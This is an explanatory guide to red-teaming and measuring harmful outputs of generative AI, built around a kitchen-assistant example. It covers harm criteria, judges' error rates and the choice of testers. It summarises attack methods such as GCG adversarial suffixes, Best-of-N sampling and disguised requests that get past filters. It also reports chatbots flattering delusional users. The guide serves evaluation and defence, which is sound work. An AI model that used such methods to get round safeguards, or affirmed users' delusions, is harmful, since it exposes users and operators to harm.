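# Testing generative AI for harmful outputs: verifying listed harms, finding their conditions and updating the risk list

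## What does it mean to verify a harm on a risk list?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or audio in response to a user's input, and some also take actions, such as sending an email or running a program. Before releasing a system, its developers usually write a risk list and then test the system for the harms on it. The risk list ranks the harms the system might cause and defines each one. A harm is damage to a person, a group, an organisation or society. Tests mostly detect harmful outputs, which are text, images, audio or actions that could cause a harm according to a written rule, and rarely observe the damage itself.

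Verifying an entry on the risk list means gathering evidence that the system produces the harmful output and finding out under what conditions. A tester can establish several things about the same entry, not just a yes or no, and these require different evidence.

### Microsoft's four steps and the kitchen assistant

Microsoft's training module for developers, *Plan a responsible generative AI solution*, gives a short version of the procedure in four stages: identify potential harms, measure their presence in the outputs, mitigate them, and operate the product responsibly. These stages correspond closely to the functions in the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

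Microsoft's *Identify potential harms* describes four steps in the first stage. A team identifies potential harms, prioritises them, tests to verify the ones it has prioritised, and documents and shares what it found. Testing may also reveal unlisted harms, which the team can then add to the list. The usual way to test is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harmful outputs. In a longer overview for its cloud customers, Microsoft says the purpose of this testing is to learn "whether and how" the listed risks occur in the team's own setting.

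The module's running example is a kitchen assistant that helps chefs and amateur cooks with recipes. It might give cooking times that are too short, so that people fall ill from undercooked food. It might also supply a recipe for a lethal poison made from everyday ingredients when a user asks for one.

Microsoft asks teams to rank such entries by likelihood and impact. The poison recipe has the higher impact, but wrong cooking times are probably far more frequent, since the assistant is meant to give cooking times and few users will ask it for poison. Microsoft calls the ranking subjective and leaves it to discussion in the team, with policy or legal experts if needed.

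The likelihood of the poison recipe also has two parts: how often someone asks for it and how often the assistant complies. Red teaming provides evidence only about the second. Even if the assistant refuses or grants every poison request in testing, the team doesn't learn how many users want to poison someone.

### Why one run settles little

A language model writes its reply one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens; at zero, it always picks the most probable one. Each token affects the ones after it, so a different pick early on can turn a refusal into an answer. The same system can therefore answer the same question about roast chicken with a safe cooking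 time once and a dangerous one an hour later.

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous time in 5 percent of its replies to that question. A tester who asks once has a 95 percent chance of missing the fault. If the harmful output has probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a tester who asks twenty times would miss this fault about 36 percent of the time.

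In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how consistently models refuse the same harmful request across repeated runs. Larsen gave four openly available models 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18 and 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the twenty runs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label of all twenty in 92.5 percent of cases.

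That last figure overstates how well single runs find harms. If the model refused a request nineteen times and answered it once, the majority label is "refusal". A tester who runs the request once and sees a refusal agrees with the majority but misses that the model can produce the harmful output.

Some of the variation had causes other than random sampling. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of requests changed label. Larsen traces this to tiny differences in how graphics processors do their arithmetic and to the labelling model, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. The percentages may not hold for larger systems, because the four models are small by current standards and the requests were undisguised. The reason for repeating a test still applies to any system that samples its output.

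### The model and the application

The kitchen assistant is an application built on a model, a trained network that often comes from another company and may serve many other products. The application adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, often a store of documents such as recipes, and sometimes tools. Any of these can change what the user gets.

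Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) object that most safety benchmarks test the model alone. In *Measuring What Matters*, a framework from the Singapore government's technology agency, they recommend treating the finished application as a black box and judging it only by its inputs and outputs. They tested two public-facing chatbots this way and got notably different responses, which they attribute to differences in configuration and context. Singapore has since issued official voluntary guidelines for this kind of test, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draw on trials by more than 30 companies.

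The added layers can also make a product less safe, as document retrieval shows. In document retrieval, software looks up passages relevant to the user's request and gives them to the model along with the request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) compares the same models with and without this step (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). Many requests that drew unsafe replies without retrieval still drew them with it, and some requests drew unsafe replies only with retrieval.

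Indira Saravanan (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open models in four conditions to separate the possible causes: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer to the harmful request, with related documents that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Models that replied safely without documents did not always do so with them, and even harmless documents led some models to give unsafe replies. Passing a test without documents therefore does not show that a model is safe in a kitchen assistant that uses a recipe collection.

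Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the system. Most automated tests use an API, the programming interface for developers, because it is cheap and quick, while the public mostly uses a chat website or app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 twenty-turn conversations, half through the API and half through ChatGPT's chat interface. A language model played a user absorbed in delusions, conspiracies or pseudoscience. Human graders, who agreed with each other only moderately, scored the replies for behaviour such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed more of it in the chat interface, but the difference was smaller. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions tested are meant for evaluating how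 the chat models behave, so the mismatch is hard to attribute to a poor choice of comparison.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, also found a gap in newer systems. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Most of the nine benchmarks tested general ability, but some tested social bias and sycophancy. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Part of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models, because the companies do not disclose exactly which version answers in the chat product. Either way, a developer cannot assume that API results hold for the chat product.

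Because a team cannot predict the direction of the error, it cannot add a safety margin to a result for the model and apply it to the product. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing the model, usually through its API, to find gaps that the application will have to cover, and also testing the application, preferably through the interface its users will see. Testers should do this before and after the team adds mitigations (changes meant to make a harm rarer or less severe), and should report which route they used. If the bare model supplies a poison recipe and the kitchen assistant's filter blocks it, the team has learned that the assistant depends on its filter to prevent this harm, but has not verified the harm for the assistant.

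### Four claims about one entry

When a team reports that it has "verified" a harm, it may mean any of the following.

| Claim | For the kitchen assistant | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harmful output can occur | The assistant has supplied a recipe for a lethal poison | One output, with its input on record, that meets the written rule and that others can reproduce |
| It occurs under stated conditions | The assistant shortens cooking times when the user asks for a quick meal | Repeated runs with and without the request for speed, and no other change |
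| It occurs at a stated rate | 2 in 100 answers about poultry give too short a time | A defined set of inputs, a fixed procedure, a fixed rule for what counts, and enough runs |
| It harms people | Cooks who followed the assistant's times fell ill | Evidence about people, such as illness reports or a comparison with cooks who did not use the assistant |

The first claim is the easiest to support and the hardest to refute. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, explains this asymmetry using odds. Let ε be the probability that a testing procedure reports a reproduced harmful output from a system that cannot produce it, for example because the "poison" it described is harmless. A reproduced finding then multiplies the odds that the system can produce the output by a factor of 1/ε, which is twenty if ε is 5 percent.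 If the output is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, because a system that produces it once in a million attempts will nearly always look the same in testing as one that never does. Goh and colleagues conclude that a perfect safety score does not imply zero risk. Failure to confirm an entry is therefore not enough reason to remove it from the risk list.

Testing a claim about conditions requires a comparison. One test Microsoft suggests for the kitchen assistant is to request quick recipes with ingredients that need thorough cooking. The test is based on a guess that the demand for speed is a condition of occurrence, a feature of the input, system, user or setting that changes how often the harmful output appears. One undercooked recipe in reply to a "quick" request does not confirm the guess, since the assistant might have given the same cooking time without the word. The tester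 has to make the request with and without the word, and repeat both versions because the output varies from run to run. Indira Saravanan's four document conditions follow the same design, except that the documents vary instead of the wording.

Red teaming identifies harms and the inputs that produce them. Claims about rates require measurement, which estimates how often a harmful output occurs over a defined set of inputs. Microsoft warns against treating specific examples as a metric for how pervasive a harm is. Red teamers choose inputs they expect to work and build on one another's successes, so forty poison recipes in a week may come from forty separate weaknesses or from one trick that a tester found and the others copied.

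In the training module, Microsoft tells teams to review the red team's successes to help determine the "realistic likelihood" of harmful output in use. This is consistent with the warning above if teams treat the successes as a starting point. The successes show that the likelihood is not zero and can help teams choose inputs for measuring it, but their count is not itself an estimate.

Microsoft's *Measure potential harms* describes how a team prepares diverse inputs for each harm, submits them, and sorts the outputs by strict criteria fixed in advance. The team first tests a small set by hand to check that the results are consistent and the criteria clear, then automates the test for a larger set. The results provide a baseline for comparing later versions. Microsoft also runs red teaming and measurement side by side in its own operations. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026)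 describes an AI Red Team that carried out more than 100 operations in 2025 and a central programme of systematic measurement.

Even a carefully measured rate of harm applies only to a specific model and test setup. Kaur points out that the rate depends on the model, the way of eliciting the output, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling procedure, and that changing any of the last four alters it even when the model stays the same. Microsoft's procedure uses inputs that the team considers likely to produce the harm, so a 10 percent success rate does not mean that 10 percent of users' conversations will produce it.

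Output tests alone cannot show that people come to harm. Guidance can blur the difference between an output and a harm, because the common "harms" that Microsoft lists for generative AI are themselves outputs, such as content that is offensive or contains factual inaccuracies. If a model gives too short a cooking time for chicken, someone falls ill only if a cook follows the advice, the chicken carries a pathogen, and nobody notices that it is pink. For deliberate misuse, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that current red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could use it, and that reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. A red team could record a poison recipe as a success even if any search engine returns it, so that it adds little to a poisoner's abilities,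 or if it has the wrong ingredients and may add nothing.

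## How is an output judged to be harmful?

A tester who looks for dangerous cooking times can compare each answer with a food-safety table. No such table exists for a listed harm like "harmful misinformation", and two careful people can disagree about whether the same reply qualifies. The rate of harmful outputs that a test reports therefore depends on the harm criterion, which is the written rule for sorting outputs, and on the judge that applies it. The judge can be a person, a language model or a classifier, which is a program trained to sort texts into categories.

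### From a vague entry to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face when they study ideology or democracy. Nobody can observe these concepts directly, and people disagree about what they mean. The paper adapts a four-level framework from the social sciences: a broad concept, an explicit definition, the measurement instruments, and the measurements they produce.

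At the first level, "harmful misinformation" covers everything anyone might mean by the term, from false claims of election fraud to bad advice about preserving beans. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers about how they choose which claims to check. The paper treats all misinformation as harmful to some degree, but a hoax about a celebrity's death as less urgent than a false claim that certain toxic seeds give immunity to COVID-19. It rates claims on five dimensions: social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness.

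These ratings help fact-checkers set priorities, but they don't include a threshold for harmful misinformation. A team testing a chatbot has to choose that threshold itself and decide which dimensions matter. For example, likelihood of spread matters much less for a recipe that one cook reads at home than for a social media post.

For the kitchen assistant, the team might define harmful misinformation as a false claim about food that a reply presents as true and that could lead a cook who believed it to make someone ill. To score replies, the team writes a harm criterion that a judge can apply to one reply at a time, with examples and counterexamples. It also chooses the judges and decides how to combine their answers.

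| Reply | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honey is fine for a six-month-old. | Harmful | False, and honey can give an infant botulism |
| Searing a steak seals in the juices. | Not harmful | False, but nobody falls ill from believing it |
| Some parents give babies honey. Don't, because it can cause botulism. | Not harmful | Mentions the practice in order to warn against it |
| Leave raw chicken under a full moon and the salmonella will get bored and go. | Not harmful | An obvious joke |

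Wallach and colleagues want teams to separate disputes about a definition from disputes about the instrument that applies it. Suppose a dietitian objects that a recipe for home-canned beans can contain no false statements and still omit the step that prevents botulism. This is an objection to the definition, which ignores omissions. If a judge marks the warning about honey as misinformation, the definition may be fine and the instrument at fault. One reason to separate the two is that users, policymakers and members of affected groups can argue about a written definition, whereas few people outside machine learning can argue about how a classifier works.

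Many teams check an instrument only by comparing its output with labelled examples, which Wallach and colleagues consider too narrow. They suggest also checking that the scores resemble those from another validated instrument for the same concept and differ from scores for a different concept. If the kitchen assistant's misinformation scores rise whenever a reply mentions illness, the judge is probably detecting the topic rather than misinformation. Teams should also consider what will happen once someone acts on the scores, since a filter built on a judge that mistakes warnings for misinformation would remove the warnings.

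### Doing what the tester asked and causing harm

Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that the judge counts as successful. "Success" can mean that the model did what the tester asked, or that its output could cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) opens with an example of the difference. A model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. The model has more or less complied, but the headline is unlikely to mislead anyone.

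The common kinds of judge treat such cases differently because they test different things.

| Judge | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal-phrase matching | Whether the reply lacks every phrase on a list of typical refusals |
| Safety classifier | Whether the text fits the harm categories or the rule for which its makers trained it |
| Language-model judge | Whatever its prompt specifies, with the model's own notion of harm filling the gaps |
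| Human annotator | Whether the reply meets written guidelines, as far as the annotator can verify it |

Refusal-phrase matching is the crudest method. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase, and as a success otherwise. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 phrases, including "I cannot", "never" and "is not". A poison recipe that tells the reader never to inhale the fumes would therefore count as a refusal, while a useless reply with no listed phrase would count as a success.

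Safety classifiers differ in what text they assess and what they check for. The classifier from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, checks whether a reply is an unambiguous instance of the behaviour the tester requested. Meta's Llama Guard 3 takes both the request and the reply and labels the text safe or unsafe. OpenAI's Moderation tool is given only the reply and has no category for misinformation, so it isn't designed to detect the harm in our entry.

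A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given instructions, ranging from one line asking for a harm rating to a page of rules. Such judges often raise false alarms. When people checked 500 verdicts for *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, they found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model being tested had refused and then added harmless related material, such as advice on prevention.

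How well a language model judges harm also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The models also gave inconsistent verdicts when the researchers paraphrased or translated the same reply. Misleading food advice is probably more like bad financial advice than a violent threat.

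Human annotators can take account of context, but they can only judge what they can check. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history. Annotators' guidelines also differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, had annotators count partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice. Wan and colleagues used different criteria depending on severity. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal. For fake news or insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. Both sets of labels are "human ground truth", but the two guidelines would lead to different labels for the pizza-powered Tesla.

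Microsoft offers cloud customers automated safety evaluations in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the severity of each output, and the service reports the share above a threshold. Microsoft compared these ratings with people's ratings of the same material, including 500 short English texts. The ratings often matched for sexual content and self-harm, but less often for violence and hate. Microsoft attributes this partly to the guidelines for people and for the model, which had diverged over time. Some of the mismatch may therefore arise because people and the model were given different definitions of the same harm, and improving the model's accuracy wouldn't remove it.

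### Eight judges on the same outputs

Researchers seldom say which criterion they mean. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming from major AI, language-processing and human-computer interaction venues. Of these, 23 did not define harm, 23 used a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that judged the outputs, and only five developed their own, with some overlap between these groups. Most of the papers therefore relied on the criterion that came with a borrowed dataset, classifier or prompt.

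To see whether this affects results, they applied eight judges from those papers to the same outputs. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused English collection, and sent them to two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An attack called GCG added a computer-optimised string of characters to each request to make the models less likely to refuse. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts and counted 48 as harmful.

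The table gives each judge's success rates and its errors against those labels. Kappa measures agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than chance.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
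| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, criteria stated | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria stated | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The rates range from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. Similar totals can also come from quite different verdicts. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies, close to the true count of 48, but only 13 of the flagged replies were among those 48.

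The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation also gave opposite results on which model was weaker. According to the HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 gave in more than twice as often as Llama-3, although the gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. According to OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 gave in more than twice as often as Llama-2, and that gap was significant. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

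The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful replies, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator considered harmless. Refusal-phrase matching identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Mentioning a bomb while declining to help seems to have been enough for OpenAI Moderation to flag a reply.

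Some disagreements had less to do with error. When Llama-3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. The success rate also depended on the cutoff used on a rating scale. One GPT-4o judge's ratings gave a rate of 4.6 percent when the researchers counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful, and 1.3 percent when they counted only the maximum score.

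The human labels are only a reference point because they come from one annotator, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round. Another person might have labelled some replies differently. Both models are old and small, all requests were in English, and 48 harmful replies are too few to estimate any judge's error rates precisely. The four GPT-4o prompts also differed in ways other than whether they stated criteria, so the table can't show how much stating criteria helps.

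The choice of judge mattered less when the difference was large. Wan and colleagues also tried a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the judge. A team can probably rely on almost any reasonable judge to detect that a mitigation has cut a success rate from 90 percent to 5 percent, but if the rate has gone from 5 percent to 4 percent, the choice of judge may decide the result.

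### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. If either condition isn't met, large samples don't fix the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 percent and GCG had 31 percent. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies under varied settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG drew only one reply. A request that works on only 1 percent of tries has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so we can learn little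 from the comparison about which attack is better. They liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

To test the effect of repetition alone, they also sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88 percent on the same model, and most scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of elaborate attacks may come from trying many times.

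The second condition can fail because of the inputs. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests in the political activities category and found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. The original study had presented its high success rate in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models violated the policy. A judge that tests for compliance would count every reasonable answer to a reasonable question as a success.

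The condition can also fail because the judge makes mistakes. The effect of those mistakes depends on how common the harmful output is, and a formula from epidemiology can partly correct for it.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it does not flag. Measured against Wan and colleagues' human labels, Llama Guard 3 flagged 45 of 48 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 94 percent, and left 972 of 992 harmless outputs unflagged, a specificity of 98 percent.

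Call the true rate of harmful outputs *t*, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*. The judge flags a share *s* of the harmful outputs and a share 1 − *c* of the harmless ones. The observed rate is the sum of the two:

observed rate = *s* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)

Collecting the terms in *t* gives:

observed rate = (*s* + *c* − 1) × *t* + (1 − *c*)

Subtracting 1 − *c* from both sides and dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 gives the true rate:

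***t* = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent flags 5 percent of outputs, the estimated true rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4 percent. The net effect of the judge's errors accounts for nearly a third of the observed rate. With this judge, the observed rate is too high when fewer than about 17 percent of outputs are harmful. Above that level, misses outnumber false alarms and the observed rate is too low.

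To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a team needs outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 such outputs narrow the uncertainty in the corrected rate to a range of ten percentage points. That range is adequate for a rate of 30 percent but too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.1 percent.

The formula also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new outputs as it was on the labelled ones. Even if the judge has the same overall accuracy on two systems, it can compare them unfairly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful outputs half the time. The judge is right on 80 percent of outputs from each, yet it labels 46 percent of the first system's outputs harmful and 60 percent of the second's. This can happen if it has 76 percent sensitivity and 84 percent specificity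 on the first system, and 90 and 70 percent on the second.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents in 855 situations, with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Human annotators found unsafe replies in 9.7 percent of situations without memory and 20.7 percent with it, a rise of 11 points. An automated judge found them in 13.3 and 33.6 percent, a rise of 20 points. The judge's specificity, the share of safe replies it correctly labelled safe, was 95 percent without memory but 83 percent with it. Memory did make the agents less safe, but nearly half of the 20-point rise came from the judge's errors.

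Correcting a harm rate for classifier error can make it less accurate if the classifier's accuracy was measured on a different model. The HarmBench classifier flagged 17 of the 22 Llama-2 replies that the human annotator labelled harmful, but only 10 of the 26 from Llama-3. Correcting Llama-3's result with the accuracy measured on Llama-2 would give a rate of about 0.9 percent, which is further from the annotator's 5.0 percent than the uncorrected 1.9 percent.

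*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such borrowing can reverse a comparison. The judges in this test assessed the correctness of exam answers, not harm. On biology questions, one judge's value of *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The formula divides by this value, so a small value magnifies every error in the numerator. In the biology test, a corrected comparison with shared labels gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model, which requires some of the labelling that an automated judge was supposed to save.

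### Why rare harms are hard to count

Suppose the kitchen assistant gives harmful misinformation in 0.1 percent of its replies, and the team runs the same judge, with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, on 100,000 replies. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful replies and 1,998 (2 percent) of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 2,088 flagged replies, or about 2.1 percent of the total, and only about 4 percent of the flags are correct.

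If the team then improves the assistant so that the true rate falls tenfold, to 0.01 percent, the judge's figure drops only from 2.09 to 2.01 percent. On a chart of the judge's figures, this improvement would be hard to notice, and so would a tenfold rise in the true rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

In principle, the correction recovers the right answer from these figures, but it needs an extremely precise value for specificity. If the team believes specificity is 98.1 percent when it is really 98.0, the formula returns 0.21 percent, twice the true rate. If the team believes it is 97.9, the formula returns a negative rate. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 75,000 human-labelled harmless replies, which is about as much work as judging the test outputs by hand.

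False alarms also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. A judge with 98 percent specificity would almost certainly flag at least one of 392 harmless replies if its errors were independent. An attack that needs only one flagged reply would then be counted as successful even if the system never produced the harmful output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that generates up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the one the judge scores as most harmful. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrong flags.

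### Human review, labelled samples and second judges

The simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged outputs. In the kitchen example, a reviewer would read 2,088 replies instead of 100,000, which would take a few days, and find 90 harmful ones. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity gives an estimate of 100. The reviewer must also be accurate, because wrongly confirming just 1 percent of the false alarms would add 20 to the count. Reading only the flagged outputs can't reveal what the judge missed, even if it overlooked a whole type of misinformation, as OpenAI Moderation did.

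To estimate a judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it catches, people have to label some of the outputs it passed. A random sample works well for a common harm. But if only one reply in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of a thousand would contain about one harmful example, too few to estimate sensitivity. Teams can add harmful outputs that red teamers have already found, but these may be more blatant than those in ordinary use, which would lead teams to overestimate the judge's sensitivity. Microsoft recommends continuing periodic manual tests after automation to check that the automated method still works as expected.

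Adding a second judge is cheaper. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, using it to recheck the 2,088 flagged replies would leave 81 harmful replies and about 40 false alarms still flagged. About two in three of the remaining flags would be correct, up from one in 23.

Automated judges' errors may not be independent, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on open models. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings. Judges may share weaknesses, such as reacting to alarming words regardless of how they are used in the reply.

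The same audit found that judges performed only slightly better than chance on average, whereas most judges in Wan and colleagues' test were highly accurate. Much of the difference probably comes from how the outputs were selected. The audit included only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, so each could be highly accurate overall and still do badly on the remaining 122, which were more difficult.

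Disagreement between judges can at least help people choose which replies to check. The eight judges split on 112 replies, about a tenth of the total. Someone who read only those would have found 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator labelled harmful.

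## How do testers try to produce a listed harm?

A judge can assess only the outputs that the testers' inputs produce. If nobody asks the kitchen assistant about home canning, even a perfect judge won't find its bad advice on botulism. The result of a test therefore also depends on who writes the inputs and what instructions they have.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how red teaming of generative AI usually works. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix faults and test later models. Microsoft's planning guide divides the testing into rounds. Testers begin with open-ended testing and record any problem they find. The team turns the findings into a list of harms, which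 guides testing in later rounds.

### Choosing the testers

Microsoft recommends a mix of testers who know the product's subject, testers with an adversarial mindset and security experience, and ordinary users who had no part in building the product. For the kitchen assistant, a food-safety specialist would know which steps in a canning recipe prevent botulism. A security tester would try to get the poison recipe by disguising the request. A parent with twenty minutes to make dinner would ask hurried questions that the other two would miss.

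Ordinary users matter to testers because they can trigger many harmful outputs without attacking the system. *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public challenge that Singh and colleagues describe, asked participants to find safe-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. A prompt for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) says that a harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it, but that most safety research assumes an attacker. It reports the experience of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024.

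Testers also need subject experts to recognise some harmful outputs. Microsoft's red team found that language models judge hate speech and explicit sexual content well enough but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, the team called in specialists to assess content that neither it nor a model could evaluate.

Prompts translated from English can miss how people express a harm in another language. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes an exercise in which specialists at the safety company ActiveFence wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Their Bengali prompts on hate speech used the phrasing of a particular nationalist movement, which a translator working from an English list would probably have missed. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese,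 Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume this holds for languages with less training data, and they want testers to redefine harms for other political and cultural settings as well as translate the prompts.

Knowledge of AI seems to matter less than creativity and persistence. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its image tools. The testing started from about a hundred descriptions of prohibited images. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team who was surprised that many of these hackers knew little about AI but got around the filters by being creative and persistent.

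Organisers then have to decide who tests what. Microsoft suggests assigning specialists to the harms they know and considering whether to switch assignments between rounds, so that a different tester looks at each harm. Testers also tire, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Much of that content is distressing, and Snap's testing platform blurred harmful images until the tester chose to see them.

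### From open-ended testing to a list

In the open-ended round, testers explore the system freely instead of looking for specific harms. According to Microsoft, this can reveal blind spots in the team's understanding of the risks. The testers still need a briefing that covers the purpose of the round, which features to test, how long to spend, how to record results and whom to ask for help.

Ofcom found that teams often use scenarios and personas to give their exploration some structure. The scenarios include ordinary use, deliberate misuse and attempts to get past a filter. The kitchen team might ask one tester to act as a student with a slow cooker and another as the parent of a baby.

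Suppose the "student" finds that the assistant recommends putting dried kidney beans straight into the slow cooker, which may not get hot enough to destroy a toxin in the beans. The team could record this as a fault in one recipe, or it could write a broader entry, "instructions that leave a natural toxin in the food", with a definition and the beans as an example. With the broader entry, the next testers can also try other beans, cassava or green potatoes.

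In Microsoft's training module, the team identifies and prioritises harms before testing, while in the planning guide it draws the list from open-ended testing. A team can combine the two approaches by drafting a list in discussion without showing it to the first testers, then comparing it with what they find.

### Guided rounds and two cases from Microsoft

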